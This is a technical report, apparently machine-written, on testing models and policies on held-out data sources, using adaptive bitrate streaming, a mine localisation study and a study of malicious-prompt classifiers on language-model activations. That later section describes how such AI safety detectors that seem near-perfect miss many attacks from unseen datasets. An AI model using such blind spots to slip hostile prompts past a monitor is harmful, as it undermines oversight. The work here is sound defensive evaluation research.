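# Testing learned policies on held-out data sources

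## Policies, data sources and train/test splits

To test a model on held-out data sources, testers keep every example from some sources, such as one hospital or one mobile network, out of training and then measure how well the model does on them. Machine learning practitioners ordinarily shuffle all the examples together and set some aside at random, so the model is tested on the same hospitals and networks it was trained on. A good score is then evidence that the model works for those hospitals and networks, but may be a poor guide to how well it works for others.

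Most of the models considered here are policies. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to its next action, and in this report the rule is a trained model. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a policy is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

### Bitrate streaming and trace replay

The running example is adaptive bitrate streaming. A video service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. Chunks at higher bitrates look better but take longer to download. The player downloads chunks one at a time into a buffer, and the video freezes if playback empties the buffer. Before each download, the policy chooses a bitrate. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a small neural network to make this choice. Its inputs are the throughput (the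 data rate achieved) and download time of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the buffer level, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate chosen. Its output is a probability for each of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second.

Training on live video players would be slow, so researchers train and test on traces, which are recordings of conditions over time. In bitrate streaming, *CrystalBox* (2023) defines a trace as the throughput over time of the connection between a viewer and a streaming platform. A trace set is a collection of traces from one measurement campaign or network. Mao and colleagues used two trace sets, one of broadband measurements from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and one of 3G measurements from mobile devices on buses and trains in Norway. Each trace set is a source, meaning the origin that a group of examples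 shares. In other fields, the source may be a hospital, a user or a code repository, and benchmark papers often call it a "domain".

Replaying a trace in place of a live network is called trace-driven simulation. The simulator models only the part under study, here the video player, and takes the behaviour of everything else from the recording. For each chunk the policy picks a bitrate, which fixes the chunk's size s. The simulator divides s by the throughput c in the trace to get the download time. It drains the buffer b by that time and then adds the chunk's playing time L:

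b_next = max(0, b − s/c) + L

If the download takes longer than the buffer lasts, playback stalls for s/c − b seconds. Real players also pause downloading when the buffer is full, which this version of the equation leaves out. The simulator of Mao and colleagues gets through 100 hours of video in 10 minutes this way. *ReForge* (2026) still uses this set-up, and each episode replays a random trace from the dataset, starting at a random point.

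The usual score is called quality of experience, or QoE. It adds up the quality of the chunks, then subtracts a penalty for changes in quality and a penalty for stalling. In the form that Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SABR*, give for a video of N chunks:

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − δ Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)| − μ Σ Tₙ

Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q converts a bitrate into a quality value, and Tₙ is the stalling time in seconds. The weights δ and μ set the penalties for changes in quality and for each second of stalling. The simplest choice, which appears in Mao and colleagues and in earlier work, uses the bitrate in megabits per second (Mbps) as the quality and sets δ = 1 and μ = 4.3. One second of stalling then subtracts as much from the score as a chunk at the top bitrate adds.

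In an invented example, a player has 4 seconds of video in its buffer, each chunk lasts 4 seconds, and the connection slows down after the first chunk.

| Chunk | Bitrate (Mbps) | Throughput in trace (Mbps) | Download time (s) | Stall (s) | Buffer afterwards (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.85 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The qualities add up to 4.80. The penalties are 1.65 + 2.10 = 3.75 for the two changes and 1.6 × 4.3 = 6.88 for the stall, so the score is 4.80 − 3.75 − 6.88 = −5.83. A policy that stayed at 1.20 Mbps throughout would never stall on this trace and would score 3.60.

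On a trace with a steady 3 Mbps, the order reverses. The bold policy can go from 1.20 to 2.85 Mbps and stay there without stalling, for a score of 6.90 − 1.65 = 5.25, while the cautious policy still gets 3.60. Which policy is better depends on the traces, and therefore on their source.

Replay assumes that the recorded throughput would have been the same whatever the player did, a weakness that no choice of test data removes. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) call this the exogenous trace assumption in *CausalSim*. Real connections violate it because Internet transport protocols need time to discover how much bandwidth is available, so a player that requests small chunks may record a lower throughput on the same line. Mao and colleagues saw this on an emulated 6 Mbps link and eliminated it there by turning off a server setting that makes connections start slowly again after a pause.

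Alomar and colleagues looked for the same effect in data from Puffer, a public streaming experiment that randomly assigns viewers to bitrate algorithms. Random assignment should give every algorithm the same mix of network connections, yet viewers' throughput differed clearly between two of the algorithms. A trace set therefore depends on the algorithm that was running when it was recorded, as well as on the network. Ignoring this dependence can reverse a conclusion. An ordinary replay simulator predicted that a retuned algorithm would have 1.34 times the stall rate of a reference algorithm, but on Puffer it had 0.7 times that rate.

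### Training, validation and test sets

Practitioners usually divide their data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing between its versions and settings, and a test set saved for the final score. The *Cross-validation* guide for scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, explains why the validation set is needed. If practitioners adjust settings until the test score looks good, knowledge of the test set leaks into the model, and the score no longer measures performance on new data.

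When data are scarce, k-fold cross-validation can replace the fixed validation set. It splits the training data into k parts, trains k models, each with a different part left out, scores each model on its left-out part, and averages the k scores. A separate test set should still be kept for the final evaluation.

Test results support a claim about future data only if the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the same process generates every example, independently of the earlier ones. The test set is then a fresh sample of the data the model will later be used on. According to the same scikit-learn guide, this assumption "rarely holds in practice". Grouped data violates it, because samples from one patient resemble each other more than samples from different patients do. The same is true of traces from one bus route.

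For a policy, it makes sense to count each whole trace as one example, with one replay giving one score. The chunks of a streaming session are not independent, since the buffer before chunk 3 in the table above results from the choice at chunk 2.

Mao and colleagues made 1,000 traces of 320 seconds from the FCC measurements, and another 1,000 by sliding a 320-second window across 30 minutes of Norwegian recordings, so many of those windows must overlap. They pooled the two sets, trained on a random 80% and tested on the remaining 20%. This is a random split, which divides the examples without regard to their source. They note that in the main experiments the training and test traces therefore came from the same networks, although no test trace was in the training set. They also report separate tests on other networks. A later paper, *Improving Adaptive Real-Time Video Communication Via Cross-layer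 Optimization* (2023), describes the same random 80/20 split over four public trace sets and cites the suggestions of earlier work as the reason.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that much reinforcement learning research at the time tested policies in the exact environment they were trained in, as with Atari video games. Even a random split of traces into training and test sets was a stricter test than that.

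### Sources as a mixture

A little notation makes the difference between splits exact. It comes from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of datasets with labelled sources. Number the sources d = 1, …, D, and let P_d be the distribution of examples from source d. In the original an example is an input with its correct answer and its source label. For a streaming policy it is a trace, and P_d is the distribution of traces that one network would produce. Training data and test data are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

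P^train = Σ_d q_d^train P_d

P^test = Σ_d q_d^test P_d

The weight q_d is the share of source d in the mixture. Weights are never negative and add up to 1, and a source with weight zero is absent.

A *random split* gives every source the same expected share of the training and test sets, so q^test = q^train and the two mixtures are the same distribution. Test data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). In the corpus of Mao and colleagues, both weights are one half, so a test set of 400 traces holds about 200 from each network. A random split will almost never hold out a whole source by chance. Even if a source has only ten examples, the chance that all ten land in a 20% test set is about 0.2¹⁰, or one in ten million.

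In *domain generalisation*, training and test share no source, so q_d^train is zero wherever q_d^test is above zero. An example would be training on only the FCC traces, with weights (1, 0), and testing on only the Norwegian ones, with weights (0, 1). This is called a source-held-out split. Koh and colleagues note that the task is tractable only because the test sources are typically similar to the training sources, as one hospital is to another. The usual aim is a low average error on the test sources.

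In *subpopulation shift*, every test source also appears in training, but in a different proportion. Training data might be 90% broadband and 10% mobile, and test data the reverse. The usual aim is low error on the source where the policy performs worst.

In either of the last two cases, the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, so they are out-of-distribution (OOD). A dataset can also combine the two. One WILDS dataset consists of satellite images labelled by year and region. The test years come after the training years, while the regions are the same in both sets, and the model has to do well on each region separately.

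A tester can calculate the effect of a shift in the mix of known sources, but not of a shift to a new source. Let S_d be a policy's expected score on source d. Its expected score on any mixture is the weighted average Σ_d q_d^test S_d. Suppose a policy scores 1.5 on broadband and 0.5 on mobile traces. A random split with equal weights will give a score of about 1.0. If the audience later becomes 90% mobile and the two networks themselves stay the same, the score will fall to 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.6. No mixture of these two sources can score below 0.5, which explains the interest in the worst source when the future weights are unknown. The score on a third network can't be calculated from the first two, so a tester has to measure it, or measure something similar and argue from the resemblance.

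The notation does not define when two sources count as separate. Two trace sets may have different names and come from different campaigns while P_1 and P_2 are nearly the same, in which case holding one out tests very little. *NSMA* (2026) criticises bitrate research for treating a policy as robust when it does well on several differently named trace sets, though neither the names nor the mean and variance of the throughput show how hard the traces are. Kirk and colleagues warn that even when test data come from a different distribution, they may simply be easier, so a small gap between training and test scores need not mean that the model generalises well. Benchmark designers have nonetheless begun to keep whole trace sets apart; Luo and colleagues, for instance, supply separate OOD sets alongside the ordinary test sets.

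### Actions that change the states

A policy's examples are traces, and unlike other models, its own actions help determine its next input. If a streaming policy requests too much data, its buffer nearly empties, and it has to make its next choice from that state. An image classifier that misreads one slide still gets the same next slide.

Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, give the formal version, with bitrate streaming among their examples. The next state depends on the current state sₜ, the action aₜ and an outside input zₜ, which here is the bandwidth:

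sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, zₜ)

The outside input z follows its own process, which the policy's actions do not affect. (This is the exogenous trace assumption again, and real throughput satisfies it only roughly.) A new data source changes that process but not the mechanics of the player, whose buffer fills and drains by the same rules. The states the policy visits depend on the bandwidth and on the policy's responses to it, so a new source also changes the mix of buffer levels and past bitrates from which the policy has to act.

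Policies that learn by copying an expert show most clearly how badly this can go. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that if such a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in expectation over T steps, whereas independent errors would give Tε. The first mistake may lead to states the expert never entered, where the policy has had no training and errs more. For a video of 48 chunks and an error rate of 1%, the worst case is about 23 mistakes, compared with about half a mistake if errors were independent. Errors compound much less where recovery is easy, and a video player can often recover by taking a few chunks at low quality.

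Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because the policy trains in the states that its own choices produce, but only on the training traces. A policy trained on steady broadband may rarely have had a low buffer during training. On a mobile network, it could reach that state within a few chunks and respond badly, which would keep the buffer low. Two policies that replay the same held-out traces will also face different states. In the slow trace of the worked example, the bold policy has 4 seconds in the buffer when it begins its third choice, while the cautious policy has 6.8 seconds.

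## Why a random split overstates performance on a new source

After a random split, nearly every test example comes from a source that also appears in the training set. The training examples from that source provide information about the test example that no training example provides about a new source. A small statistical model gives the size of this advantage.

### The error on a known source and on a new one

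Suppose a model has to predict the throughput of a connection in Mbps, and the sources are mobile networks. Example j from source i has the outcome

y_ij = μ + b_i + ε_ij

Here μ is the overall mean, b_i is the offset of source i (how far it lies above or below the mean), and ε_ij is noise that varies between examples. The offsets have variance σ_b² and the noise has variance σ_w². All offsets and noise terms are independent with mean zero. The training set holds m examples from each of K sources. The model can identify each example's source but has no other useful input.

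On a random split, the model can predict the mean of the m training examples from the test example's own source. This mean equals μ + b_i plus the average of m noise terms. Subtracting it from the new outcome cancels μ and b_i and leaves only noise, so the expected squared error is

σ_w² + σ_w²/m = σ_w²(1 + 1/m)

The variance between sources, σ_b², has dropped out. However much the networks differ from each other, the random-split error stays the same.

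On a new source, the model has no examples to average and falls back on the grand mean of all Km training examples. The grand mean equals μ plus the average of K offsets plus the average of Km noise terms. The error now contains the new source's own offset and noise as well as those two averages:

σ_b²(1 + 1/K) + σ_w²(1 + 1/(Km))

With σ_b² = 4, σ_w² = 1, K = 5 and m = 100, the squared error is 1 × 1.01 = 1.01 on a random split and 4 × 1.2 + 1 × 1.002 = 5.80 on a new source. Taking square roots, the typical error is 1.0 Mbps on the random split and 2.4 Mbps on the new source.

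More data from the same five networks would hardly help. With 10,000 examples per network instead of 100, the error on a new network is still 5.80. Training on 50 networks lowers it to 5.08, but it can't fall below σ_b² + σ_w² = 5 unless the model has inputs that predict an unseen network's offset.

The error on a new source can exceed 5.80, because that figure applies only if the model detects that the source is new. A neural network has no built-in rule for doing so. If it treats the new source as a randomly chosen training source, the two sources' offsets do not cancel, and the error rises to 2σ_b² + σ_w²(1 + 1/m) = 9.01. A model that ignores sources and always predicts the grand mean avoids this mistake but does worse on the random split, where its error is σ_b²(1 − 1/K) + σ_w²(1 + 1/(Km)) = 4.20.

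| What the model predicts | Squared error on a random split | Squared error on a new source |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the source it recognises, or thinks it recognises | 1.01 | 9.01 |
| Grand mean | 4.20 | 5.80 |

A tester relying on the random split would choose the source-recognising model, which does worse on a new network. Although the grand mean ignores source labels, it also scores better on the random split than on a new network, because it already includes the test networks' offsets.

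### When ordinary cross-validation is unbiased

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, use the same model with additional predictors. They find that ordinary k-fold cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the error on future data when the left-out fold and the remaining folds have the same joint distribution as the future data and the training set. This means the training data must be as informative about the left-out examples as they will be about the future ones.

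Ordinary cross-validation is unbiased if future examples come from the same sources, with the same offsets, but it usually underestimates the error if they come from new sources. Correlation between examples therefore does not invalidate cross-validation by itself, and Rabinowicz and Rosset criticise earlier work for assuming that it does.

For squared error and a linear model, they also derive the size of the bias. When the new source is independent of the training data, the true error exceeds the expected cross-validation error by

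(2/n) Σ Cov(ŷ_i, y_i)

where n is the number of examples, y_i is a left-out answer, and ŷ_i is the prediction for it from the other folds. This is twice the average covariance between predictions and answers that comes from shared offsets. The table above fits the formula. The grand mean contains the test source's offset with weight 1/K, so the covariance is 4/5 = 0.8 and the bias is 1.6, which is the difference between 4.20 and 5.80. The source mean contains the whole offset, so the covariance is 4 and the bias is 8, the difference between 1.01 and 9.01.

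The formula also explains why a random split can give a biased estimate even when the model is not given the source labels. Rabinowicz and Rosset give the example of generalised least squares, a regression method that does not use estimated offsets in its predictions. Its coefficients still depend on the offsets of the sources it was fitted to, so ordinary cross-validation remains biased. In *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, Yuval and Rosset (2025) extend the result beyond linear models. They show that the condition for unbiasedness applies to any loss function, and that for a wide class of losses, including the ordinary classification error, the bias is again an extra covariance between predictions and answers.

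The bias can lead researchers to choose a worse model, as Rabinowicz and Rosset found with retail data. In each of 50 runs, they took all the Black Friday purchases of 100 randomly chosen customers of one store, trained three models to predict the amount of a purchase, and tested them on 900 other customers. The model that did best on new customers used only the product category. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error and selected a model that also used details such as age and gender. These details are the same for every purchase by one customer, so with only 100 customers they may have partly identified the customer.

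Since the bias has a formula, a tester could estimate it and add it to the cross-validation score instead of holding out sources. In a simulation with eight large clusters of examples, the corrected score averaged about 60.1 against a true error of 60.0, but its standard deviation was 12 to 13, so a single corrected score could easily be off by a fifth. The correction also requires an estimate of the covariances and assumes that the new source's examples follow the same overall distribution as the training examples. Rabinowicz and Rosset leave sources that don't to further research. For deep networks, where refitting the model many times takes too much computation, Yuval and Rosset offer approximations that they expect to underestimate the bias.

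Rabinowicz and Rosset also see problems with leaving out whole clusters, because the data determine the number of folds and clusters of very different size or kind can distort the estimate. But an unfamiliar network where a policy will be used may also differ in kind, and holding out real networks at least includes such differences in the test.

### Phones, people and random splits in a silver mine

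Researchers have raised these problems before. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 on evaluating language technology. The 22 recurring concerns they list include dependence between training and test sets and optimistic estimates from random splits. However, few studies train the same configurations under several kinds of split, which is necessary to isolate how much a random split overstates performance.

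Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, did this with 112 configurations. Their models locate a person in a historic silver mine in Germany from a smartphone's readings of the Earth's magnetic field, which the ore distorts slightly differently in each place. Each model takes a window of readings lasting up to 14 seconds and outputs one of 95 classes, most of which represent a stretch of gallery about 25 metres long and a walking direction. Two operators recorded eleven walks with three phones side by side in a bracket.

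Platte and colleagues trained each configuration of input features, window length, network size and training settings under three splits. They scored each model by macro precision, which is the share of its predictions of each class that were right, averaged over the classes. Random guessing would score about 0.01.

| Split | Absent from training | Median macro precision | Median loss against the random split, same configuration |
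|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 0.992 | – |
| Cross-device | The test phone | 0.797 | 0.143 |
| Cross-subject | The test person and phone | 0.532 | 0.413 |

The cross-device test showed the smaller drop, but it is also a milder test, because the phones travelled together and the held-out phone recorded the same walks as the others. The cross-subject result comes from one held-out person, since there were only two operators. Performance also dropped at another site, a former uranium mine, with five phones and again two operators. The best models there scored 0.999 on a random split, 0.826 on a held-out phone and 0.611 on a held-out person.

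Part of the random-split score comes from near-copies of test windows in the training set. Platte and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping windows, and consecutive windows of length L that start s readings apart share a fraction (L − s)/L of their content. With windows of 700 readings and a step of one reading, that is 99.86%. A random split then puts an almost identical copy of most test windows into the training set. Among otherwise identical configurations, raising the step from 2 readings to 20 lowered the median random-split score by 0.042, and raising it from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. A larger step also leaves fewer training windows, so the reduced overlap does not account for all of this decline. Platte and colleagues conclude that a random-split score should be reported only as an upper bound, along with the amount of overlap.

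By the same formula, if the 320-second Norwegian windows of Mao and colleagues were evenly spaced over a single 30-minute recording, neighbouring windows would overlap by more than 99%.

The researchers could check whether the held-out tests were too harsh because they returned to the silver mine 34 months later with a newer phone and ran the old models on new recordings. The median score of the 112 models from the random split fell from 0.992 to 0.333. The comparison is rough because the later score covers only the 42 classes that were still accessible, and the team had to reconstruct the positions of the markers that define the classes, so some of the errors may be labelling errors. Even so, the cross-subject median of 0.532 was a much better forecast, though still too high. Models trained under the two stricter splits did about as well on the new recordings (0.342 and 0.343) as those from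 the random split, so the choice of split changed the estimate but made little difference to how well the models performed.

### Why the random-split ranking did not transfer

An inflated score would do less harm if it still ranked the configurations correctly, because a practitioner could use it to choose a configuration. Platte and colleagues tested this with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

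| Configurations | Random split and held-out phone | Random split and held-out person |
|---|---|---|
| All 112 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 96, without those that use only field strength | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| 83, above 0.95 on the random split | −0.56 | −0.65 |

The weak agreement in the top row comes entirely from 16 configurations that received only the total strength of the magnetic field and failed under every split. Among configurations with high random-split scores, which are the ones a practitioner would consider, those that scored higher on the random split tended to do worse on a new phone or person. But the rankings on held-out phones and held-out people agreed closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.89 over all configurations and 0.82 without the 16 failures.

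One reason is that most of the random-split scores were close to the maximum, so small differences decided their order. These differences partly reflected how well a configuration exploited the particular recordings. For example, a smaller step makes windows overlap more, so a random split puts near-copies of the test windows in the training set. This can't happen when the test data come from a different phone or person.

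The best choice of inputs also depended on the split. Some configurations received the phone's orientation (roll, pitch and yaw) in addition to the magnetic field. On the random split, the four kinds of input that included orientation ranked in the top four of eight in both mines. On held-out phones and people, inputs without orientation ranked first. In the uranium mine, adding orientation to the three components of the magnetic field raised the score by a median of 0.010 on the random split, but lowered it by 0.202 on a held-out phone and by 0.174 on a held-out person, where none of 144 matched pairs improved.

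Orientation readings depend on how someone carries a phone, so a model may use them to recognise a particular recording, much as the model in the worked example uses source labels. The study does not establish this mechanism, and in the silver mine orientation helped even on a held-out person when the magnetic input was poor, such as field strength alone. A ranking of only eight kinds of input is too short to rule out moderate agreement between the splits, and the 112 configurations provide firmer evidence.

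### Shortcuts through source identity

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer within the training sources but not in new ones. In the mine, a model could at most use orientation as an indirect clue to the recording. A classifier trained on a collection of existing datasets may have a much more direct shortcut, because in some datasets every example has the same answer.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models. The classifiers apply logistic regression to a language model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes while processing the prompt. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged a very small dataset with a closely related one, then ran a leave-one-source-out test, holding out each of the 17 resulting datasets in turn and training on the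 other 16.

The classifier is scored by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets of six of the datasets, which came from the same sources as the training data. When whole datasets were held out, the AUC was 0.912. The share of malicious-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8%.

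| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two scores in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points; the gap of 16.5 is Fomin's figure.)

All four classifiers scored 0.996 or higher in cross-validation, which did not show that the Qwen classifiers' scores would fall about twice as much as the others' on held-out datasets. It also did not show how much the classifiers would differ on a particular dataset. On InjecAgent, one of the held-out datasets, the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the prompts and the classifier on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

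A dataset with only malicious or only benign prompts has no AUC of its own, so Fomin calculated the held-out AUC by pooling the predictions for all held-out datasets. The pool mixes scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. This mismatch may cause some of the drop in AUC, but it can't explain all of it, because the AUC ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655 when the six datasets with both kinds of prompts were scored separately.

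#### Datasets with a single class

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones. Together these eleven hold 61% of all the prompts. If a classifier can identify which of them a prompt came from, for instance from its business-email layout, it can label the prompt correctly without using the content of the request.

Fomin's dataset sizes and shares of malicious prompts let us calculate how accurate a classifier could be on a random split if it used only the dataset each prompt came from. A lookup table that always gave the more common class in a prompt's dataset would be right on every prompt from the eleven single-class datasets and on about 74% of the rest, or about 90% overall. The real classifier on Llama-3.1-8B was right on 81.8% of prompts from held-out datasets. The table could therefore score higher on a random split than the real classifier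 did on new datasets, even though it could not classify prompts from a new dataset.

Single-class datasets are not the whole explanation. Fomin repeated the comparison on mixed datasets only, leaving out one that was 95% malicious. The average gap between cross-validation and held-out performance on the remaining five was still 12.5 points. On one of them, half malicious and half benign, accuracy fell from 94.5% on its official test set to 69.1% when the whole dataset was held out. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. (Each pair of figures comes from different samples of the same dataset.)

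#### Can a classifier recognise the dataset?

A classifier can use dataset identity as a shortcut only if it can recognise the dataset from the activations. Fomin trained a separate logistic regression to predict which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, using features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that converts the activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt and each meant to represent one recognisable concept. The regression was right 96.6% of the time with these features and 89.1% with the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

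This result shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the prompt classifier used it, since datasets on different subjects would be easy to tell apart anyway. Fomin therefore measured how much the two tasks rely on the same information. The 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset held 9.2% of the norm of the prompt classifier's weights, while 16 random directions would hold about 0.4%. Some overlap is expected because eleven datasets have only one class, so knowing the dataset gives the answer for those prompts.

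#### Coefficient retention

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin compared the classifier's coefficients with and without each dataset. Let w_j be the coefficient of feature j when all datasets are in training, and w_j^(−i) its coefficient when dataset i is left out. The retention of the feature is

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A low retention means the weight depends on one particular dataset, and a negative retention means the coefficient changes sign, for example so that the feature indicates benign instead of malicious. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full classifier and coefficients of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.3 when each of three datasets is missing in turn. Its retention is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15, so 85% of its weight depended on the third dataset.

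Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts barely separated malicious from benign prompts and mainly indicated which dataset a prompt came from. The other six were active much more often on malicious prompts and would have passed a simple check. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

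The counts depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama-3.1-8B, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%. A feature can also have low retention and still be useful on a new source, because logistic regression can shift weight between features that carry similar information when the data changes.

In a follow-up test, Fomin removed all the identified shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and the average AUC on the mixed datasets changed only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features took over their role. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and treats retention as a diagnostic tool.

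#### Seven attempts to close the gap

If a classifier relies on dataset identity, removing that information or stopping large datasets from dominating training should help. Fomin tried seven such methods, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Method | Change in overall held-out performance (points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
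| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting examples by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of prompts | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Setting the identified shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

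None came close to the gap of at least 8 points. Fomin did not search the settings exhaustively, and results from training against a second classifier varied widely between runs, so better versions of these methods may exist.

Removing the 16 directions that identify datasets lowered performance on new datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02. The directions that identify datasets therefore also carry information that helps on new ones. The effect differed widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on one and a loss of 34.4 on another. Reweighting has a more basic limitation because it only changes the shares of the datasets already in training. It adds no information about the missing dataset, just as reweighting five networks cannot reveal the offset of a sixth.

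The gap may also arise because a held-out dataset contains kinds of prompts that the remaining datasets lack. Fomin also held out whole categories of prompts, which removes related datasets together. Accuracy on two datasets of plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% when each was held out alone to 44.6% when both were held out, so having a related dataset in training had helped a great deal. Yet when each was held out alone, accuracy was 90.8% on one and 42.8% on the other, despite their similar content. Missing content and dataset-specific wording and format probably both contribute to the gap, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

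## How to build a split that holds out whole sources

Before dividing the data, a tester has to decide what should count as new. Fomin ran two tests on plainly harmful requests. Holding out one of the two datasets of such requests tested the classifier on a new collection of a familiar kind, and holding out both tested it on an unfamiliar kind.

### From the deployment claim to the test score

The procedure has eight steps.

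1. Write down the deployment claim, for example: "This policy will work for mobile operators that are absent from our traces, in countries that our traces cover."
2. Choose the unit that will be new in deployment. It may be a user, a device, a site, a measurement campaign or a period.
3. Label every example with its unit. Do this before cutting recordings into windows, so that overlapping windows get the same label.
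4. Put each unit entirely in training or entirely in the test set.
5. Fit all preprocessing on the training sources only.
6. Audit the split for duplicates and for test sources with close relatives in training.
7. Train the model and choose its settings without using the test sources.
8. Run the test once.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain that a medical model's intended use should determine the unit to split by. If the model will diagnose new patients, its training and test sets must contain different people. If it will predict the future state of patients in its training data, the test should use later records from the same people. If it will be used at another hospital, the test should hold out whole hospitals. Dhar and colleagues found similar advice in research on language technology, that the purpose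 of the evaluation should determine the split.

Preprocessing steps such as scaling inputs, filling in missing values, selecting features and setting decision thresholds can each carry information from the test sources into the model. Suppose throughput on the training networks averages 5 Mbps with a standard deviation of 2 Mbps. Scaled with these values, a reading of 1 Mbps on a slow new network becomes (1 − 5)/2 = −2, an unusual input. If the tester instead subtracts the new network's own average of 1 Mbps, the reading becomes 0, the same as an average reading on the training networks. This test is fair only if the deployed player will also know the new network's average before it makes its first choice.

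Following this rule can lower a score considerably. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects facial action units (movements of particular facial muscles). They held out each of five image datasets in turn and used nothing from it in training or tuning, not even to set the decision threshold. On UNBC, a dataset of people in pain, the model ranked images well for action unit 6 (raised cheeks), with an AUC of 0.837. But its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was only 0.419 at the fixed threshold of 0.5. A threshold suited to UNBC might have raised the F1 score, but choosing one would have required labelled images from that dataset.

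The last two steps are easy to break by accident. Saeb and colleagues warn that researchers very often choose settings that minimise the error over the whole dataset, including the test data. A team that has changed its policy after looking at the test sources needs new test sources for its final score.

### An example with routes, operators and countries

An invented dataset contains 600 traces of mobile throughput from three countries, with two operators per country, five bus routes per operator, and 20 traces per route. As in the previous section's statistical model, a trace's throughput is an overall mean plus random offsets for its country, operator, route, and the trace itself. The country offsets have a variance of 2, and the offsets at each of the other three levels have a variance of 1. The model predicts a held-out trace's throughput as the mean of the closest group left in training.

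| Held out each time | Closest group left in training | Claim that the test supports | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 19 traces from the same route | Another trip on a known route | 1.05 |
| One route | 4 routes of the same operator | A new route of a known operator | 2.26 |
| One operator | 1 operator in the same country | A new operator in a known country | 4.21 |
| One country | 2 other countries | A new country | 6.30 |

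For a held-out operator, the prediction is the mean of the other operator in the same country, so the country offset cancels. The two operators' offsets contribute 1 + 1 = 2. The route offsets contribute 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, because the prediction averages over five routes. The noise contributes 1 + 1/100 = 1.01, because the prediction averages over 100 traces. The total is 4.21.

A company that only wants to add bus routes should expect an error of about 2.26, and holding out whole countries would give an estimate nearly three times as high. A company entering a new country would underestimate its error sixfold if it held out single traces.

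In real recordings, traces from different sources often share other conditions. Researchers may carry phones connected to several operators' networks on the same bus, so every operator's traces pass through the same tunnels. Holding out one operator then leaves traces from those tunnels in the training set, much as the phones in the silver mine shared the same walks. To test a new operator on a new route, the tester has to remove from the training set every trace that shares either the operator or the route. With five operators, ten routes and 20 traces for each combination, a test on one operator and one route has 20 test traces and 720 training traces, and 260 traces go unused.

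Traces from the same route or country can also come from different periods. An operator may upgrade its network between two campaigns, and a split by route or country will not reveal the effect if both campaigns appear in training. If the claim is about next year, the test traces should be later than all the training traces.

### Four ways to hold out sources

A tester who has settled on a unit can still choose between several designs.

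| Design | Training runs | Main weakness |
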